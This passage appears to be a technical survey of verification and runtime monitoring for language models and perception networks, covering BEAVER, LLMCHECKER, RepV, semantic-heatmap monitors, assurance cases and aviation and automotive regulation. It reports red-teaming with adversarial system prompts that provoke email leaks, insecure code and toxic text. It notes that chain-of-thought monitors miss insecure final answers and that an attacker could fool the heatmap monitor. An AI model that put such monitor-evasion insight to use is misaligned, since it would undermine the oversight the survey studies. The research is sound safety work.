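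Users set a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text per run can reach this point in fewer runs. Any such method must expand every incomplete text whose probability exceeds the tolerance. BEAVER expands only these texts, because adding tokens never makes a text more probable.

The experiments used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, with adversarial system prompts designed to provoke violations. Responses could have up to 16 tokens for leaking email addresses and up to 32 for writing insecure code or toxic text. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, "safe" if it is at least 0.9, and "open" if the bounds can't decide. The table shows the number of prompts in each category:

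| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled responses at random and computed bounds from the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling did, with less than a quarter of the runs, because random sampling keeps repeating likely responses.

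BEAVER is better at finding violations than at ruling them out. It certified only 14% of the insecure-code cases as safe and left 46% undecided. A prompt certified as safe may still produce a violation in up to one response in ten.

The bounds are deterministic, but they apply only to the given prompt and weights, with unmodified sampling at temperature 1. They also don't cover what the model would write after the 32nd token. As with a concept representation map, their meaning depends on the oracle, which for toxicity is the trained classifier Detoxify.

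### Model checking a tree of likely tokens

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, also build a tree of responses to one prompt, but they decide in advance which branches to keep. At each step, their tool LLMCHECKER keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold $\alpha$ or it has kept $k$ tokens. The remaining probability goes to a final state where generation ends.

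A scoring function labels every text in the tree, for example by counting male and female terms. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. An existing model checker then computes the probability that a condition holds at some point ("eventually") or at every point ("always"). Users can thus express requirements about the order of events during generation.

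The tests used six models with up to 7 billion parameters and extended short texts by 2 to 10 tokens. Gross and colleagues gave two models the opening words of the novel *Lolita* and computed the probability that the next five tokens would closely match the original. The probability was 6% for Gemma-2B and 33% for Gemma-7B, from trees with about 1,800 states each. Other trees were much larger. For "The player won because", with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$, the tree for five tokens from Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check. The probability of text leaning towards male terms was 3.65%, and towards female terms 0.30%.

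These figures are exact for the reduced tree but not for the model. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the tree may retain as little as $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the probability after five tokens, or less when the limit $k$ applies. If the discarded texts count as not satisfying the condition, 3.65% is a lower bound. When Gross and colleagues raised $k$ from 9 to 32,000 in a two-token test, the result rose from 0.4% to 0.5% and the number of states rose from 499 to 9,637.

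The problem is worse for "always" properties. In a readability test with ten tokens, $\alpha$ was 0.6, and $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.6%. Gemma-2B had a probability of 1.58% and Llama-2-7b had 0. This difference may mean only that Gemma's likely tokens are more probable, so more of its text stays in the tree. BEAVER avoids this ambiguity by adding all unexplored probability to the upper bound.

The result applies only to the exact prompt, as in BEAVER. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" led to much higher probabilities of male terms than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

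### RepV: a latent space for plans

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) checks plans that a language model writes for robots against rules in ordinary language, such as "Yield to pedestrians". Unlike BEAVER and LLMCHECKER, RepV can assess new plans and reworded rules, but it estimates whether its verdict is correct instead of proving it.

In RepV, a second language model, the interpreter, takes the plan and the rule and outputs a verdict on whether the plan complies, with an explanation. An off-the-shelf text encoder turns the plan and the explanation into 1,536 numbers, and a small trained network reduces these to 10. In this 10-dimensional latent space, a flat boundary separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. If a new case falls on the incorrect side, RepV reverses the verdict.

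To create training labels, Yang and colleagues wrote 15 rules in both ordinary language and temporal logic. They converted 400 plans into finite-state machines and used a model checker to determine which complied with the rules. They call a case "safe" when the interpreter and the model checker agree, so a plan that drives into pedestrians counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly reports the violation.

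In one example, the interpreter judged that a plan for crossing an intersection broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The case fell closer to the centre of the "wrong" cluster, so RepV concluded that the plan complied, with an estimated probability of 97.1%. The model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

RepV was at least 95% accurate on a driving simulator and a wheeled robot with the same tasks, and at least 90% on a legged robot and a drone. Each test checked 40 plans against five rules. These are good results for so little training data, but the stated probability is less reliable than the term "guarantee" suggests.

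The probability comes from another 400 labelled cases. If a new case lies at distance $d$ from the nearest cluster centre, RepV reports

$$\hat p = P(\text{a case belongs to this cluster} \mid \text{its distance from the centre is at most } d).$$

This formula averages over all the cases closer to the centre, which are usually easier. Suppose 98 of the 100 cases within distance 1 belong to the cluster, but only 5 of the 10 cases between 1 and 1.1 do. For a new case at distance 1.1, the formula gives $103/110 \approx 94\%$, although about half of the cases near that distance belong to the other cluster.

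The estimate also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the 400. Yang and colleagues drew those 400 cases from the driving simulator, so the assumption fails for the drone. They also used RepV's estimates to fine-tune the planner, which improved compliance by 10 to 20% but changed the distribution of plans again. They then ran plans on real robots with a stated guarantee of over 90%, but the calibration data do not support that guarantee.

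All the test rules had temporal-logic versions, because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. When a rule has such a version, an engineer can run the model checker directly. This takes less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for RepV, and returns a proof about the plan's formal model. RepV is useful for rules that nobody has formalised, but its accuracy is hardest to measure on those rules.

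### Proof and statistical guarantee

Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts independently from some distribution, run a model once on each and observe no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% at $p \approx 0.001$. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 would still allow 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million such prompts. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about 3 million samples without a failure. The result applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. An attacker searching for a harmful prompt draws from a different distribution, and so do users whose habits have changed.

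A proof covers every input within its scope, including any an attacker chooses. The 2025 contest illustrates the risk of relying on a weaker guarantee. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, α,β-CROWN returned 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples, while NNV reported 190 properties as proved and found no counterexamples. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV probably used its statistical method here, which works on larger networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers allowed for small rounding errors in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong.

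Deterministic and statistical guarantees can be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues computed deterministic bounds for each of 300 prompts per task, drawn at random from a large set of requests and adversarial system prompts. Because the sample is random, standard statistics can extend the results to the whole set. With 95% confidence, at least 46% of all the insecure-code prompts in the set are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. The true share may be higher, because prompts that the bounds left undecided are counted as not risky.

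### Outputs and internal concepts

BEAVER and LLMCHECKER establish facts only about text. If BEAVER shows that a model almost never reveals an address, the reason could be that the model recognised the request as harmful or that it doesn't know the address. RepV uses a latent space, but that space represents the written plan and another model's explanation of it. It contains none of the planner's activations, so it can't show whether the planner represented a pedestrian.

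Wadhwa and colleagues come closest to examining a model's reasoning in a test of two models that write a chain of thought before answering. Among cases where the chain contained secure code, BEAVER certified a more than 10% chance of an insecure final answer in 22% for one model and 49% for the other. A monitor that reads only the chain would miss these violations. But the chain is also output text and may not match what the model represents internally.

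BEAVER could in principle be extended to internal concepts. The prompt and the tokens so far determine the model's activations, so an oracle could apply a probe for roles to those activations and check a rule such as "if the probe detects that the user plans to deceive someone, the response is a refusal". The bounds would remain valid because they require only that the oracle always give the same answer for the same response. Each result would be about the probe's reading for a single prompt.

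A guarantee that covers many prompts at once would require bounds on the activations, and the attention layers make those bounds loose. Checking only the model's head would avoid them, but the guarantee would then apply only to the next token, not to a whole response.

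## Use in safety-critical systems: monitors, assurance cases and rules

A runtime monitor checks one input at a time, so it doesn't need bounds on a whole set of activations. When a car's network classifies a camera image, it already computes a latent vector for that image, and reading concepts from the vector takes little extra computation. Each check covers only the current image, but it can trigger a warning or a safe stop before a wrong output does any harm.

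### Semantic heatmaps

Hu and colleagues built such a monitor for the ResNet18 classifier in which they separated encoder errors from head errors. For each image, the monitor compares every pair of the 18 RIVAL10 concepts and records the results in an 18 by 18 table called a semantic heatmap. The cell for wheels and ears contains a 1 if the image scores higher for wheels than for ears, and a 0 otherwise.

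Developers prepare two reference tables for each output, such as "truck". One summarises images that the network correctly classified as trucks, and the other summarises images that it wrongly classified as trucks. A cell gets a 1 if the comparison held for at least 60% of the images in the group. When the network outputs "truck" for a new image, the monitor measures how much the image's table $T$ overlaps with each reference table $R$:

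$$\text{IoU}(T, R) = \frac{\text{number of cells with a 1 in both tables}}{\text{number of cells with a 1 in at least one}}.$$

The monitor flags the image if its overlap with the "wrong" table is larger than its overlap with the "correct" table. Suppose there were only four comparisons and the new image had the values 1, 1, 0, 1. Its overlap would be 2/3 with a "correct" table of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2/4 with a "wrong" table of 1, 0, 1, 1, so the image would pass.

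Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on deliberately altered images and on ordinary mistakes. PGD, FAB and FGSM are standard attack algorithms.

| Faulty inputs | Faulty inputs flagged | Good inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited change per pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD, limited total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
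| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The paper summarises detection accuracy as about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. For the first four rows, that is roughly the average of the two columns, so it hides that the monitor missed at least a quarter of the altered images. The 9.7% is less concerning because the network still classified 96.3% of those images correctly.

The evidence for the 80% rate on ordinary misclassifications is weak. The rates for individual classes range from 50 to 100%, with 80% for trucks. Hu and colleagues attribute the low total of 16.3% to the small number of misclassified images, but a combined rate can't be lower than the rate for every class, so they must have calculated the total differently. The test set for this row contained about 41 misclassified images, or about four per class. The 80% for trucks probably means four out of five, which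 is compatible with a true rate from 28 to 99%.

### What 80% is worth in a safety argument

Suppose the monitor really did flag 80% of the wrong outputs and pass 80% of the right ones. ResNet18 misclassifies 3.27% of the test images, or 327 out of 10,000. The monitor would catch 262 of these errors and raise 1,935 false alarms, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. The error rate among the images it passed would fall from 3.27% to about 0.8%. With the figures in the last row of the table, the error rate would fall only to 2.9%.

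A fourfold reduction is useful if a false alarm does little harm, for example when a person can look at the image again, but a car can't brake for one image in five. Combining several frames would reduce false alarms caused by random fluctuations. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, though, so the monitor may make the same mistake on all of them. Someone who knows how the monitor works could also design an attack that reproduces the "correct" table, and the experiments didn't include such attacks.

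A simpler monitor, which flags every image that CLIP and ResNet18 classify differently, would do better on this test set. It would catch at least 89% of ResNet18's errors, because CLIP classified that share of those images correctly. Given CLIP's overall accuracy of 98.79%, it would also raise about 42 false alarms on the roughly 4,800 images that ResNet18 classified correctly, or fewer than 1%. Hu and colleagues mention using CLIP this way but consider it too computationally heavy to deploy. The heatmap monitor needs only the affine map and the stored tables.

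Heatmaps may be more useful for debugging. For trucks, encoder errors changed the table more than head errors did, especially in comparisons involving wheels or text, though this finding is based on only 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. A developer could respond by collecting more training images with wheels or text.

Finding the faulty layer was harder. When the researchers damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, the method attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head. Moving the boundary so that the block counted as part of the head reduced the encoder errors to 438, as it should have. But under the original split, the method attributed most of the errors to the head even though the damage was in the encoder.

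### From a written requirement to an automaton

Many requirements concern a sequence of events, which a heatmap can't capture because it describes a single image. In November 2025, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center proposed two tools for such requirements. REACT uses language models to translate written requirements into logic, and SemaLens uses vision-language models to check the translated requirements against images.

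Their example is an experimental rover. Once it is on a designated path, it must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model rewrites this requirement in a restricted form of English that allows only one reading of each sentence. Since the original is ambiguous, the model produces several versions. REACT then shows the engineer sequences of events on which the versions disagree, and the engineer accepts or rejects each sequence until one version remains. Another tool converts that version into temporal logic. A simple formula for the requirement is

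$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{onPath} \Rightarrow \text{eventually coneEncounter}\big).$$

SemaLens turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that updates its state with each new image. This formula needs only two states, "nothing due" and "cone due". The automaton enters "cone due" when the rover is on the path without a cone, and goes back to "nothing due" when a cone appears. The requirement counts as satisfied while the automaton is in "nothing due". In Mavridou and colleagues' example sequence, the monitor returns "true" from the third image onward.

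SemaLens checks the predicates "on path" and "cone encounter" by comparing the image's CLIP vector with the vectors of captions for each predicate. A predicate counts as true if the similarity is above 0.4. Con_spec does not use this kind of threshold.

The automaton can magnify the errors of its predicates, because a single false detection of a cone clears the requirement. If CLIP wrongly detects a cone in 1% of images, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in 100 images is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. The formula also has no deadline, so if the rover gets stuck, the monitor stays in "cone due", just as it would if the rover were slow. An engineer would have to add a limit, such as 500 images.

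SemaLens replaces the relations "on the path" and "reaching the cone" each with a caption about the whole image, although its creators know that vision-language models are weak on complex spatial relations. The rover's requirement is comparatively easy to check if the camera is mounted on the rover, because the rover is then always one member of each relation. A rule about a pedestrian and a van would not have this advantage. The proposal contains one worked sequence and no error rates, so it shows how the parts connect but not how reliable the monitor is.

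### An assurance case with named concepts

A car maker has to argue that a safety-critical function is safe enough before selling it. An assurance case is a structured argument for this, in which each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence such as test results. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) builds part of an assurance case around a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and computes the class from those alone.

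Their example is a system that hands control to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign on a motorway. Missing a sign is dangerous, so the main requirement concerns recall, the share of real roadwork signs that the classifier detects. With an ordinary network, the argument can't be broken down further, but a bottleneck lets engineers add recall requirements for the four concepts that define the sign: a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and the construction symbol. A reviewer can then trace the main requirement to specific parts of the network and to test results for each part.

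The bottleneck made the classifier somewhat worse. Over 50 training runs, average accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, and recall for roadwork signs was about 2 points lower. The table shows how concepts and labels agreed on 12,630 test images, where one wrong concept makes the whole set count as wrong:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
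| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues find the 57 cases worrying because the classifier gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. Every wrong label came with a wrong concept, so the errors arose in the part that turns pixels into concepts, which is still an ordinary neural network.

The engineers can also check at runtime whether the predicted concepts make sense together. The proposed rules require exactly one main colour and one shape, and allow at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. In one example from Costa de Araujo and colleagues, the model detected no colour or shape on a priority road sign, which these rules would flag. But the rules would not have caught the one roadwork sign that their best model missed, because the model detected the white background, red border and triangle but not the symbol, and that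 combination exactly describes a yield sign.

No rule about the concepts alone could catch the missed roadwork sign, because a single missing concept turns one valid description into another. The proposed severity measure has the same limitation, since it counts how many concepts are wrong. The missed sign scores 1, the lowest possible value for an error, although it is the most dangerous mistake in the study. A snow warning that the model mistook for a "keep right" sign scores 7 and also passes all five rules.

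The concept requirements are also less independent than they appear, because the researchers assigned concepts to classes rather than to images. Every picture of a roadwork sign therefore has the same four labels. Since the construction symbol appears only on that sign, a detector for the symbol is trained on the same examples as a detector for the whole sign. The researchers acknowledge that correlated concepts make it hard to tell what the model has learned.

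A formal proof could strengthen one step of this case. The part that turns concepts into a class has 43 yes-or-no inputs and 128 hidden neurons, which is small for a modern verifier. A verifier might be able to prove that the output is "roadwork" whenever the construction symbol is present, whatever the other 42 inputs are. However, that part made no mistakes in the test when its inputs were correct, so the proof would add little where the evidence is weakest. Pedestrians would be harder still because, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues note, a pedestrian's defining features are too subtle to list as simply as those of a sign.

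### Moving relations into a symbolic world model

In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026) propose proving properties of an explicit symbolic world model, such as a scene graph. Vehicles and drones would convert what the network perceives into this model. Checking that "the pedestrian is in front of the van" would then mean comparing two stored distances, without having to find the relation in a latent vector. The group includes the lead researcher behind NeuroStrata and one of the inventors of specification networks.

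Their framework, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, combines this architecture with testing and formal verification. Each component comes with a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it promises about its outputs. Suppose the perception component promises that, in daylight, every pedestrian within 50 metres appears in the world model with a position error of at most 0.5 metres. The planner promises that, given such a model, the car stops in time. A verifier can check the planner's promise and check that the two contracts fit together. If both checks succeed, then in daylight with a pedestrian ahead,

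$$P(\text{car stops in time}) \;\ge\; P(\text{perception keeps its promise}).$$

This has the same form as the bound for a specification network, and the right-hand side still has to come from testing. But a developer who replaces the perception network only has to re-establish that network's contract and can keep the planner's proof.

Zheng and colleagues also want the interface to include, along with the word "pedestrian", the evidence for the detection, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. The component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

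A separate runtime layer uses the Simplex architecture, in which a capable learned controller drives and a monitor switches to a simple verified controller when necessary. The switch must happen early enough for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, whose fallback controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, covers 4.5 metres during the delay and $15^2 / (2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres while braking. With the position error of 0.5 metres added, the monitor must switch when the reported distance to a pedestrian falls to 23.75 metres. Shielding is a milder intervention that blocks or changes individual actions but leaves the learned controller in control.

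Some thresholds can't be calculated this way, such as how uncertain a detection may be before the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues would set these by testing, and they state that such thresholds are evidence rather than formal guarantees. A monitor as imprecise as the semantic heatmaps would raise so many false alarms that the fallback controller would do much of the driving.

### Where errors of perception remain

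If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the world model contains no distance to compare with 23.75 metres. The monitor therefore does not switch to the fallback controller, which would not brake either if it relied on the same world model. Zheng and colleagues concede that in this case the later reasoning can be formally correct even though the world model is wrong. They list consistency between several sensors as an open problem. A fallback controller with its own radar, for example, would not depend on the camera network detecting the pedestrian.

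Verifying the model's own representations has the same gap, since a concept score computed from a faulty latent vector is also faulty. The two approaches differ more in what they can express and explain. An explicit world model can represent several objects, ordered relations and rules over time, and engineers already have tools for proving properties of such structures. But they must design the system around the world model, and it leaves out whatever the detector didn't report. Checks on internal representations apply to an existing network. They can show that its output contradicts its own concepts, as in a head error, but they work poorly for relations.

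For a vehicle still in design, the world model is the better basis for relational safety rules, and internal checks could complement it. For example, if a pedestrian probe fires but the scene graph contains no pedestrian, the interface could report "unknown" and the car could slow down. But the probe may also miss the pedestrian if the error arose in the encoder, as most of ResNet18's errors under attack did.

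### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described its approach to AI at a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It wants evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. Applicants should be ready to explain how they chose and labelled their data, how they verified that the model generalises and is robust, and how they will detect problems after deployment. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Proofs about concepts could be part of this evidence, but the list doesn't require them.

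According to EASA, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This could apply to a language model that drafts formulas if engineers check every one. If a safety-related activity relies on a tool's output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

The detailed rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, by Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning, systems that operate without a human present, and symbolic AI, which is relevant to architectures like the one Zheng and colleagues propose.

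A joint industry committee of SAE International's G-34 group and its European counterpart, EUROCAE's WG-114, is writing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Slides from August 2025 (SAE International, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. The existing software standard, DO-178, remains mandatory for the conventional software on board, but Mavridou and colleagues point out that it wasn't designed for neural networks.

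### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

The main AI safety document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024. It describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, but it doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail. A presentation by Critical Systems Labs quotes the document as explaining that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible. Manufacturers must instead build an argument for each project, and they could use a concept-based assurance case to do so. An older standard, ISO 21448, calls for an argument that the network's mistakes won't lead to hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer can therefore count a fallback controller towards this argument even if nobody has verified the network.

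General standards for checking neural networks deal more with pointwise robustness than with concepts. For example, the ISO/IEC (2025) draft standard on verifying AI systems refers to a separate technical report on the formal assessment of robustness.

The EU AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law, which its Article 108 amends, and it treats road vehicles similarly. Makers of cars and aircraft will therefore encounter most of these duties in their own sector's rules.

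The Act states its duties in general terms. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write the technical specifications for them. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) examine how to break legal obligations into parts that engineers can test, verify or document. As with a formal property, someone must still specify the details of a duty such as "appropriate robustness", including which inputs it covers and which changes in the output count as a failure.
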